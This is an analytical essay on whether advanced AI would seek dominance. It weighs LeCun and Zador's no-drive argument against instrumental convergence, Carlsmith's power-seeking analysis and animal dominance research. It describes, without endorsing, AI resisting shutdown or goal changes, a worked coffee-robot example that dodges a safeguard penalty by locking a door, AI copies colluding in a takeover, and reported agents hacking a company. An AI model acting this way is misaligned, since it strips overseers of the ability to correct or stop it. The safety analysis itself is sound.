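# Would Advanced AI Compete with Humans for Dominance? Drives, Instrumental Goals and Technical Rivalry

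## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would compete with humans for dominance is a disputed question in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The best-known exchange about it began in 2019 with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They saw intelligence as a means of reaching goals, and argued that it doesn't produce a wish to dominate, just as having horns doesn't.

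LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and a reader later collected the comments as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that the people who worry about AI do not assume any such drive. They expect an AI to seek power and its own survival because both help with almost any goal. For example, an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, since that would end its trading. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

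Neither side believes that intelligence brings with it a wish to dominate, so they agree on more than the tone of the thread suggests. The physicist Stephen Hawking, known for his warnings about AI, had already granted this point in his answers to questions from the public, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A biologist had argued that species compete because billions of years of selection have favoured high reproduction, and that an AI would have no such history. Hawking agreed that nobody should assume evolved goals in a designed machine, but he said, as Olds would four years later, that survival and resources would help the machine with whatever goal it did have.

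*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment of the thread, found good points on both sides but complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air". That complaint concerned a technical matter, fixed task environments. A simpler source of confusion is that the thread mixes three questions: what an AI would want, why a conflict with people would start, and what would decide it. LeCun commented on all three, and held that intelligence sets no goals, that designers would build safeguards into an AI's objective, and that a specialised defensive machine would beat a rogue one. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two were true.

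### What an AI would want

A *dominance drive* is a built-in motive to rank above others for the sake of rank itself, not for what rank brings. An office worker has one if she fights for the title of team leader even though it carries no extra pay or authority. The psychology paper *Social dominance and multiple dimensions of psychopathology* distinguishes the desire for rank from three things that usually accompany it: the behaviour people use to pursue rank, the ways they express dominance or subordination, and the rank they actually hold. This distinction matters for AI because a system could behave in ways that gave it control over people without having any desire for rank.

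Even in humans, the desire for dominance is hard to separate from other motives. *Cheating at the Top*, a study of dominance and dishonesty, raises the possibility that dominant people seek power less for its own sake than because it frees them from constraints and lets them monopolise resources. The study offers this only as an interpretation of its findings on dishonesty. If it is right, some of what looks like a dominance drive in people is a means to something else.

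A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to reach something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone values a completed tax return, but most people file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of the things they do value. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had used the word "drives" for instrumental goals that many different systems would share. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected that the word suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist, and nobody has an urge of that kind to do their taxes. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. The ambiguity still causes confusion, because someone who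 denies that an AI would have a drive to survive, meaning an instinct, may not disagree with someone who affirms it in Omohundro's sense.

Bostrom calls the idea *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. He paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. As a rough analogy, a navigation app with better route-finding gets a driver to the hospital or the casino sooner, but does not affect which one the driver chooses. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and he adds that it does not imply that designers could easily give a highly intelligent system the goal they want.

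LeCun and Zador's premise, that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, is close to the orthogonality thesis. It reassures them because an intelligent machine need not want to rule, but Bostrom warns that, on the same premise, such a machine need not be benevolent or wise either.

An AI without a dominance drive would not have rank as a final goal. This removes one source of conflict, since a system that valued rank for itself would have a reason to compete with people whatever its task. But it could still have any other final goal, along with the instrumental goals that followed from it. The stock-market system in Olds's example has no dominance drive by construction, and whether it would seek control over anyone depends on how control would affect its returns. The absence of a dominance drive therefore only partly determines what an AI would want, and leaves open why a conflict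 would start and what would decide it.

### Why a conflict would start

The usual starting point is *misalignment*, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. In 2019, Russell gave the example of social media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. LeCun saw this as an ordinary correction of the kind every technology needs, while Russell took it as an admission that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

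A feed that maximizes clicks is misaligned, but not in conflict with anyone. Conflict starts only if a system's goals clash with what people want or need and the system acts on those goals. A person who poisons the ants in her kitchen is in conflict with them because she wants a clean kitchen and they are in the way. She has no wish to rule the ants, gets no satisfaction from outranking them, and most likely resents the chore.

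Hawking used a related case in his 2015 answers. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may not hate ants, but if the project floods a valley with an anthill in it, the ants drown. Hawking concluded that the risk from AI is competence, not malice. The person in the kitchen acts against the ants on purpose, because they are an obstacle, while the engineer may never think about them. Both patterns appear in arguments about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, relies on the obstacle version. In MIRI's *The Problem*, an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill, and a person who gets in its way counts as an obstacle just as a wall would.

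The ant example shows that one party can do great harm to another without a dominance drive, but not that AI systems would relate to people as people relate to ants. People design and train AI systems, whereas ants had no part in shaping human brains. People could also conceivably bargain with ants instead of poisoning them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists jobs that ants could do and that people would plausibly pay for, such as cleaning out pipes and chasing other insects off crops. Ants could also leave the house before anyone went to the effort of killing them. People can't make such bargains largely because they can't talk to ants, but they can already talk to AI systems.

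*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* raises a more sweeping objection. It claims, using examples from the natural world, that power-seeking agents with different goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Extending this claim to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, requires assuming that these outcomes are just as likely between humans and AGI, which the essay also asserts. A very large gap in capability is an obvious reason to doubt that assumption. Still, the essay is right that a difference in goals cannot by itself explain why a fight breaks out, since neighbours, firms and species often have different goals without fighting.

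The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has tried to specify what else a conflict would need. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans. In a 2025 essay, part of a series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith conceded that he had left this idea too vague. An AI might have some reason to seek power and a better reason not to. He therefore compares the best option open to an AI that "goes rogue", by which he means that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, with the best option open to it otherwise. The result depends on several things:

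- how satisfactory the peaceful option already is by the AI's own standards
- how much it would gain from success
- whether it objects to anything it would have to do along the way
- how bad failure would be, and how likely

He gives the example of an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She may well want the money but decide against it because her salary is good enough, she thinks theft is wrong, or she expects to be caught.

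### What would decide a conflict

The chance of success depends on the kind of contest, and the word "dominance" carries associations from the study of animals. In ethology, the science of animal behaviour, dominance is a relationship between two individuals. According to *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant*, it exists where the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. A *dominance contest* is a contest over rank, and it normally ends when one side submits. For example, two dogs in a household dispute a place on the sofa until one looks away and climbs down. *Psychoanalysis and Affective Neuroscience* describes submission as the signal that ends hostilities among mammals and birds with ritual fights of this kind. The loser accepts a lower rank and is not normally killed.

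An animal's rank is also different from the food and mates it gets. *The centennial of the pecking order*, a review of a century of research on dominance hierarchies, recounts how primatologists in the mid-twentieth century often treated access to food and mating success as measures of dominance. This became a problem when studies began to show that aggression, mating and access to food were often only weakly correlated. The review locates dominance in displays of threat and, above all, of subordination.

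A *technical contest* is a contest over outcomes in which knowledge, tools, resources and planning decide who wins, whether or not either side cares about rank. An everyday example is a person trying to get rid of ants in her kitchen. Submitting to her would not help the ants, because she wants them out of the kitchen. The result depends on whether the bait works, whether she finds the crack in the wall, and how many more ants are behind it.

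The far end of this scale is what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. "Domination" here describes a result and doesn't imply a desire to rule. Carlsmith points out that an advantage this large would also affect why a conflict starts. If an AI could take over easily and by many routes, the risk of failure would do little to deter it, and even a weak instrumental reason might be enough for it to try. If success is doubtful, arguing that the AI would try requires examining its motives and options in detail, which Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature has neglected to do.

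### Who the rivals would be

"Competition for domination" can mean rivalry between AI systems and people, among AI systems, or among the companies and states that build them. Evidence about one kind of rivalry is often poor evidence about another.

MIRI predicts that powerful goal-directed systems would come into direct conflict with humans over resources and control. Rivalry among AI systems could help people or harm them. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent AI to appear in a world already full of slightly weaker AI systems, which might help hold it in check. He also warns that these systems might team up against humans, or that each might stop working for the people it is supposed to serve. LeCun's idea of a defensive machine depends on rivalry between AI systems favouring people.

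Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning researcher who moderated the 2019 debate, worried about competition between the people building AI. He feared that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous AI, and that advances in AI could concentrate power in a single person or organisation. He noted that neither danger requires superintelligence. The rivals here are humans, who may have a drive for dominance even if machines never evolved one. LeCun shared part of the concern, writing that the occasional failure to keep corporations and governments in line was a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI. Competition between builders can also contribute to conflict between AI and people, because it can push companies to deploy AI too early. Richard Mallah, another participant, remarked that there are strong economic pressures to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

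### Where power-seeking could come from

Researchers have proposed three reasons AI systems themselves might seek power. The first is a built-in drive, meaning a desire for power or rank that designers put into a system or that it acquires in training. The second is instrumental reasoning, which could lead a system to seek power because power helps it achieve another goal. The third is selection across many systems, in which developers and users keep and copy the ones that gain influence and drop the rest. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has developed this third argument. LeCun and Zador's article is aimed mainly at the built-in drive.

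## The argument that AI would have no drive to dominate

In their article in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador asked why an AI would want to take over the world, and answered that it wouldn't. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means of reaching the goal but not the goal itself.
2. In animals, the drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection, which favoured them because they helped animals to survive and reproduce.
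3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. AI systems will therefore have such drives only if people build them in.

LeCun and Zador also explain why so many people believe AI would want to dominate. Humans descend from often violent primates for whom intelligence was key to social dominance, so people expect intelligence and dominance to go together. If humans had descended from elephants, they might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. This may well be how the belief arose, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, so the case against it depends on the four steps.

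The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar view in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, so the goal has to come from somewhere other than intelligence. Natural selection gave humans many goals, including power and status, but also comfort, curiosity and the well-being of loved ones. Pinker considers it a questionable extrapolation from humans to expect that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

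Pinker has a further reason for calm. He thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, and expects only "better and better gadgets", such as a translator, a driver or a machine that empties the dishwasher. A machine that can do only one such task could not take over much, whatever its goals. LeCun can't rely on this reason. He also dislikes the term "general intelligence", but he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, so his argument has to hold for systems capable of great harm.

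### From no drive to a drive to submit

LeCun extended the argument in 2023, when he was at Meta. In a post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI overtook them in intelligence, because the species on top sets the agenda. He said people would design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In another post, reported in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that evolution had given humans drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

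Some readers objected that people had used similar claims about human nature to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun answered that he did not believe in any natural hierarchy, although hierarchies undeniably exist in human societies. Harrison Dupré considered this a contradiction. The two statements are not quite incompatible, since evolution could have given humans tendencies to lead and to follow without making any particular ranking of people natural. The dispute was about humans, while LeCun's claim about AI concerns what engineers can put into a machine.

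That claim differs from the 2019 position more than it seems to. A machine would lack an instinct it never evolved without any work by engineers, but they would have to build in a drive to submit, and they could fail.

LeCun gave more detail in 2025 in response to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton believes AI will eventually become power-hungry enough to threaten people. According to Fortune (2025), Hinton proposed that instead of trying to dominate AI, people give it "maternal instincts" so that it would protect them as a mother protects a baby. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan. In a post quoted by TechSpot, he proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The main ones would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder also lists simpler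 guardrails, such as not swinging an arm around near people while holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun described these guardrails as the AI equivalent of instincts and drives in animals. He and Hinton therefore agree that a safe AI would need built-in motives that govern how it treats people. They differ over who would be in charge, since LeCun's assistant would take orders from people, while Hinton's AI would look after them as a mother looks after her baby.

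The hardwiring is a plan for future systems. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he wanted AI to be controllable and safe by design. He contrasted this with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which developers make safe by fine-tuning, or further training. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes him as calling LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the humans who wrote their training text. The quotation is second-hand but consistent with the talk. If it is accurate, LeCun does not claim that today's AI systems have the submissive drives he described in 2023.

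LeCun's view of the relationship between people and AI has hardly changed. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicted that AI would work as "a staff of diligent research assistants". Even if the assistants are better than people at solving individual problems, he said, "we will still be their boss". He compared scientists and their AI systems to a PhD adviser and a student, but noted that a PhD student, unlike the AI, is supposed to become autonomous in the end.

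LeCun has also come to rely on an argument about ability. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, as reported in Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), he rejected scenarios of human extinction and said that LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. This is a reason to think that LLMs could not take over even if they had a drive to. But it does not apply to the more capable machines that LeCun himself expects and is trying to build, so the argument about drives has to hold for those machines on its own.

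### Intelligence without ambition

The claim that intelligence does not determine a system's goals is the least disputed part of the argument. Bengio, who is far more worried than LeCun, accepts it and finds it alarming. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said his recent work has focused on how intelligence can serve unethical goals, whether people's or the AI's own.

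LeCun and Zador support the claim by comparing male and female elephants. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are intelligent but only males fight much over rank, so intelligence alone can't explain the fighting. LeCun and Zador also suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone. The elephants are weaker evidence for that because, by LeCun and Zador's own account, the sexes also differ in what they can gain by fighting, since males must win to mate.

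Proponents of this argument add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This is probably true, but it gives the argument little support. The smartest people are a small minority of any large group, so they would be a small minority of power-seekers even if intelligence made people somewhat more ambitious. To find out whether it does, one would have to compare how often smarter and less smart people seek power.

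### What biologists mean by dominance

The claim that natural selection gave animals a drive to dominate is harder to assess, because biologists mostly use "dominance" for a relationship between two animals, not for a drive. Carlos Drews's 1993 definition, cited by Thavarajah (2014), requires repeated hostile encounters between the two animals. A hen can be dominant over one neighbour and subordinate to another. Dominance in this sense cannot be inherited, although animals can inherit traits that help them to win, such as size or readiness to fight.

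Some researchers have questioned whether the winner's behaviour is the important part of a dominance relationship. *Agonism and dominance in nestling birds* recounts how enthusiasm for the concept of dominance faded after the 1960s, when it became clear that the same two animals could change places from one situation to another. Sceptics suggested that observers might be inventing the hierarchies, and that one animal's submission, rather than the other's aggression, may define the relationship. If so, an observer who sees one animal repeatedly give way learns rather little about the other's ambitions.

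LeCun's 2023 post about the apex species linked the drive to dominate to social life. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have this drive, and that orangutans lack it because they are not social. He and Zador had been more careful in 2019, when they mentioned that male orangutans occasionally fight over females.

Field research supports the more careful version. Some adult male orangutans have large cheek pads called flanges, while others go without them for years. *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* reports that flanged males on Sumatra never spend time together and are hostile when they meet. The dominant male of an area attracts fertile females with long calls. He may then stay with a female for weeks and have a near monopoly on mating with her. A lower-ranking flanged male who calls is likely to attract the dominant male as well, who chases him away.

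*No More Sneaking Around*, a review of the terms researchers use for these behaviours, notes that flanged males sometimes injure each other severely. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* estimates that flanged males fathered at least 90 percent of the infants in the study population, and reports that they can consistently displace unflanged males wherever researchers have looked. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* uses observations from 2008 to 2019 to construct a male dominance hierarchy, contrary to the assumption that the species has no use for one.

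Orangutans are not the only animals described as having dominance relationships outside a group. Drummond and Stamps (1999), in *Behavioural dominance in birds*, call dominance extremely widespread among animals and mention that researchers apply the term to territorial neighbours and nestlings as well as to members of a flock. *Dominance and Territoriality* points out that territorial neighbours, like group members, are likely to meet the same opponents repeatedly. The same is true of two male orangutans with overlapping ranges, even though they don't live in a group.

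LeCun was therefore wrong about male orangutans, but his broader argument still holds, because female orangutans are presumably about as clever as males and, by his and Zador's account, do not seek dominance. However, solitary animals do compete when there is something to win and they repeatedly meet the same rivals, so AI systems could still compete even though they are not social animals.

None of this research settles whether animals want rank for its own sake. A male orangutan who drives off a rival may care only about the female nearby, and a chimpanzee who threatens another may only want the fruit. Natural selection very plausibly explains why animals threaten, fight and give way, but it is much harder to tell from the outcomes of their contests whether it also gave them a dominance drive.

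### Rank without force

Humans can also rise in rank because others admire them. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, from prestige, which is deference that people give freely. They explain prestige by the benefits of learning from skilled people. For example, a junior cook may flatter the best cook in the kitchen and run errands for her so that he can stand close enough to see how she works. She has not threatened him, and may not care whether he admires her.

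Later research has kept the distinction between dominance and prestige. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, trace prestige to competence or the ability to benefit others. Cheng, in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, describes it as an exchange in which prestigious people may share useful knowledge or contribute to group efforts and receive deference in return. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, treat the two as separate routes to status in their study of social networks in rural Colombia.

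This complicates LeCun's statement that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate. He may be right about dominance, but competence is one of the main ways people earn prestige. An AI system that gave consistently better advice than the people around it could come to influence most of their decisions without any desire for influence, because people already tend to defer to whoever seems to know best.

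This kind of influence is not necessarily harmful. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) suggests that prestige-based leadership may provide a foundation for cooperation in many human societies. People can also stop deferring to an adviser they chose to follow, at least while they can still manage without that adviser. But LeCun defined the apex species as the one that sets the agenda, and people who follow an AI's advice on nearly everything may be setting less of the agenda than they think.

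### Whether designers are the only source

LeCun and Zador wrote that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". AI systems did not go through natural selection in the literal sense. They do not have offspring that inherit their traits with small variations, and none had ancestors that fought over mates. The absence of natural selection removes one source of a drive to dominate, but AI systems could still have the drive if it has another source.

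LeCun has asserted that AI would have no drive to dominate, and he once wrote that intelligent systems would have to be "specifically designed" to want to take over. But designers don't choose a modern AI system's motives one by one. They choose the data, the training method and the behaviour to reward, and training then adjusts an enormous number of internal values that nobody sets by hand. A tendency could therefore enter the system without anyone having designed it, just as a child can pick up an accent that no parent meant to teach.

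In his reply to Pinker, Aaronson argued that superintelligence is a coherent idea by imagining a computer that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and runs a thousand times faster. The example also shows that a machine can have motives that came from natural selection without having gone through natural selection itself, because the simulation would presumably copy whatever desire for status Einstein had. Aaronson does not expect anyone to build advanced AI this way.

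LLMs copy humans much less faithfully, but they learn from text by people who have such motives. LeCun has reportedly said that LLMs emulate those people, which concedes that they might inherit these motives. Competition between AI developers might also favour some systems over others in a way that resembles natural selection. Neither possibility shows that AI systems have a drive to dominate, but both mean that researchers need to check each system for one, because they can't deduce its absence from the history of life on Earth.

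### The loyal staff member

LeCun asked why people should feel threatened by leading machines smarter than they are, when political, business and military leaders already lead people smarter than themselves. A health minister, for example, can run her ministry even if she knows less medicine than her advisers and less law than her lawyers.

The answer depends on why the advisers accept her leadership. Like the employee in Carlsmith's example, they have several reasons not to turn on their employer, such as pay and the law. Some of these reasons apply to AI much more than others.

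A human adviser who quits loses her income and perhaps her career, but this reason to stay applies only loosely to an AI system, which has no living expenses. The system might have some reason to keep working for its operators if they help it reach its goals, though that reason would weaken if it could reach them sooner on its own.

The law applies less well to AI systems than to human advisers. A court can imprison an adviser who sells secrets. Operators can shut down or retrain an AI system, but this will deter it only if it cares about the consequences and expects to be found out. In an interview with *Time*, Yann LeCun said that designing guardrails is not as hard as people make out, because it resembles designing laws for people. But people can break laws, and police and judges deal with the cases that legislators did not foresee. LeCun wants guardrails that a system cannot break. These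 would be better than laws if they worked, but their designers would have to get the wording right without a judge to correct it.

Shared values also matter. The minister's advisers and their families are patients in the hospitals that the ministry runs, so even a selfish adviser has some interest in whether the hospitals are good. An AI system would never need a hospital, so any concern it had for patients would have to come from its training or design. LeCun's proposed empathy guardrail is meant to provide this concern. If it works, the AI will be like a decent member of staff, but the comparison with staff gives no reason to expect that it will work.

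Limited ability may be the most important restraint, and technical progress weakens it. A human adviser who wanted the minister's job would have to sleep and would need allies, any of whom might report her. Software can run day and night in many copies, and if the copies have the same aims, none has an obvious reason to betray the others.

Critics of LeCun's comparison have also pointed out that dictators often begin as subordinates. An ambitious subordinate has reason to appear loyal until he is secure enough to stop, so years of good service are weaker evidence of loyalty than they seem. LeCun could fairly answer that these men had the ambition he expects AI to lack. But if AI would be safe for people to lead only because it lacks ambition, the evidence has to come from the argument about natural selection, and the good behaviour of human staff adds nothing to it.

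LeCun's wording also allows for exceptions, since he wrote that "most" staff members have no desire to take their leader's place. Governments survive the few who do partly because other staff obstruct them. If copies of a single AI model did all of the staff's work, there might be nobody left to obstruct an attempt to take over.

Being the boss of AI systems would mean less if people supervised them loosely. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that managers who want breakthroughs should give their researchers "a very long leash" and get out of the way. Manyika asked whether people should eventually treat AI systems the same way. LeCun said that this would make sense only if the main ideas in AI had already been found, which he does not believe. He was talking about scientific progress, not safety, but in both cases, the less a manager supervises, the more the result depends on what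 the staff want.

### The missing premise

If LeCun and Zador are right at every step, an AI system would not value rank or survival for its own sake unless people had given it that goal. The assumption, common in science fiction, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will want to rule simply because it is intelligent would then be wrong. Anyone who claims that a particular system has such a desire would bear the burden of proof.

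The argument that AI would have no drive to dominate does not show that AI and humans will avoid conflict. A person can poison the ants in her kitchen without wanting to outrank them. To rule out conflict, the argument also needs the premise that an AI system's other goals, and the ways it pursues them, will not seriously harm people or set the system against them.

LeCun came closest to supplying this premise in his post on the apex species. According to The Decoder's summary, he wrote that AI is not designed to fight humans for the same resources, that neither survival nor reproduction is its primary goal, and that it would live in symbiosis with people because they decide its goals. However, a system that places no value on its own survival can still need electricity, computing power or money for a task, and people need these too. Human control over its goals would prevent conflict only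 if the system pursued what people meant, by means they would accept.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed OpenAI's badly designed sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop software from affecting anything outside them, and called such incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, the agents broke into another company without any urge to dominate it, and better engineering would have protected Hugging Face. The fact that AI never evolved an instinct for dominance is no evidence that the engineering will be good enough.

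## How an AI could seek power without wanting to dominate

Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI could seek survival and resources purely as means to other goals, and Bostrom developed the argument in 2012 and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

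He named five such things. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips, his stock example, would have a use for each:

- survival, because a system that no longer runs makes no paperclips
- keeping its goal, because a later version with a different goal would probably make fewer
- better reasoning, which would help it find better methods
- better technology, which would let it make them faster
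- resources, such as metal and energy

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many or all of these are ways of gaining power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. A person can gain this kind of power without outranking anybody, for example by saving money or learning a language.

An AI could seek power even if its final goal were harmless. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a critical study of this argument, quotes Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats. Humans might be threats, and their bodies are made of matter it could use.

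### The coffee robot

Russell gave a much simpler version in 2019, in the exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, their likely results and the rewards it gets. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would intervene. The robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to press it.

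In a milder version of the example, with invented numbers, the robot can only disable its own off switch. It scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. There is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers, and disabling the switch lowers its score by 0.01, perhaps because it takes time. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver and scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Disabling the switch is therefore optimal, even though the robot's objective doesn't include survival.

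Suppose the designers now add a safeguard term, a part of the objective that penalises harmful ways of achieving the rest. It deducts 0.10 if the robot disables the switch. This lowers the value of that option to 0.89, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. Locking the door lowers the value by 0.02, and the safeguard term doesn't penalise it.

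| Option | Value without the safeguard term | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the switch | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Lock the kitchen door | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With the safeguard term in place, the robot locks the door.

The example also shows that Russell's claim that pressing the button is optimal "however small" the risk holds only if pressing it loses the robot nothing. Otherwise, the robot gains from preventing shutdown only when the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value it would lose if shut down, is greater than what it loses by preventing shutdown, including any penalty. If the chance of shutdown were 0.005 instead of 0.05, even the robot without a safeguard term would leave the switch alone.

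Zador doubted that switching off the human would be optimal. He argued that a robot that wasn't omnipotent would risk retaliation if it attacked people, while an omnipotent one would have endless alternatives, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that his claim was only about the MDP as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador then compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct but unnatural answer. Zador is probably right that killing people is rarely the easiest way for a robot to stay switched on, but an easier method, such as locking a door, would still leave people unable to stop it.

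### LeCun's replies

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to leave out safeguards. Some of his replies are about who would win a fight. For example, he claimed that a specialised defensive machine would beat a rogue one. Other replies address whether the robot would have a lasting motive to resist people.

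LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to stop the robot before it delivers, and it depends on the task having an end. Suppose the robot has several deliveries to make, each worth 1, and the same single 0.05 chance of being switched off for good before the first. With two deliveries, the 0.10 penalty is still enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch, since leaving it alone is worth 1.90 and disabling it is worth 1.89. With three deliveries, leaving it alone is worth 2.85 and disabling it is worth 2.89, so the robot disables the switch because more coffee is at stake for the same penalty. The stock-market system in Olds's example would never finish its task, because there is always more money to make.

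LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared this to building a car without brakes. Unlike a car, however, a system that searches for the highest-scoring option may find a gap in its safeguards, as the robot did with the kitchen door. The designers could instead penalise every outcome in which people fail to switch the robot off when they should. They would then have to define those outcomes and decide, for example, whether to include one in which the robot makes such good coffee that nobody wants to switch it off.

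Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, also asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Russell answered that people do so all the time, because the standard way to build AI is to fix an objective in advance and optimise it. His main example was Facebook's platform, which maximised clicks and which he considered extremely powerful though not especially intelligent. The company later stopped maximising clicks, which supports LeCun's view that people fix such mistakes, but the episode also shows that highly capable engineers make them. Russell added that people could not simply switch the platform off, because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit.

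Richard Mallah objected that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective. Russell instead proposed building systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear. Such a robot would leave the kitchen door unlocked without needing a rule about it, because it could not be sure that people wanted it locked. Bengio liked this approach but thought researchers still had a lot to learn about teaching machines moral objectives.

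LeCun then argued that people can correct an objective later. Parents and legislators can influence human motives only indirectly, through upbringing and punishment, but engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. He also proposed making part of the objective trainable, so that the people in charge of a system could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. He thought he and Russell agreed that people must be able to update an objective, because nobody can foresee all its consequences. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

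Instrumental convergence explains how an AI could seek power without wanting to dominate. A robot built to deliver coffee will deliver none if someone switches it off or reprograms it to make tea. Both outcomes are equally bad by its present objective, so it has a reason to prevent both. Bengio worried that as AI systems and the organisations that use them gain power, a mistake in an objective does more damage and leaves people less time to react.

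Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it has not failed to take the means to it. This may be right about what makes an agent irrational, but it gives little reassurance about the robot, which still has the old objective when it chooses whether to allow the change or prevent it. By that objective, preventing the change scores higher. Gallow, who rejects most of Bostrom's list, also finds that rational agents would tend to preserve their desires.

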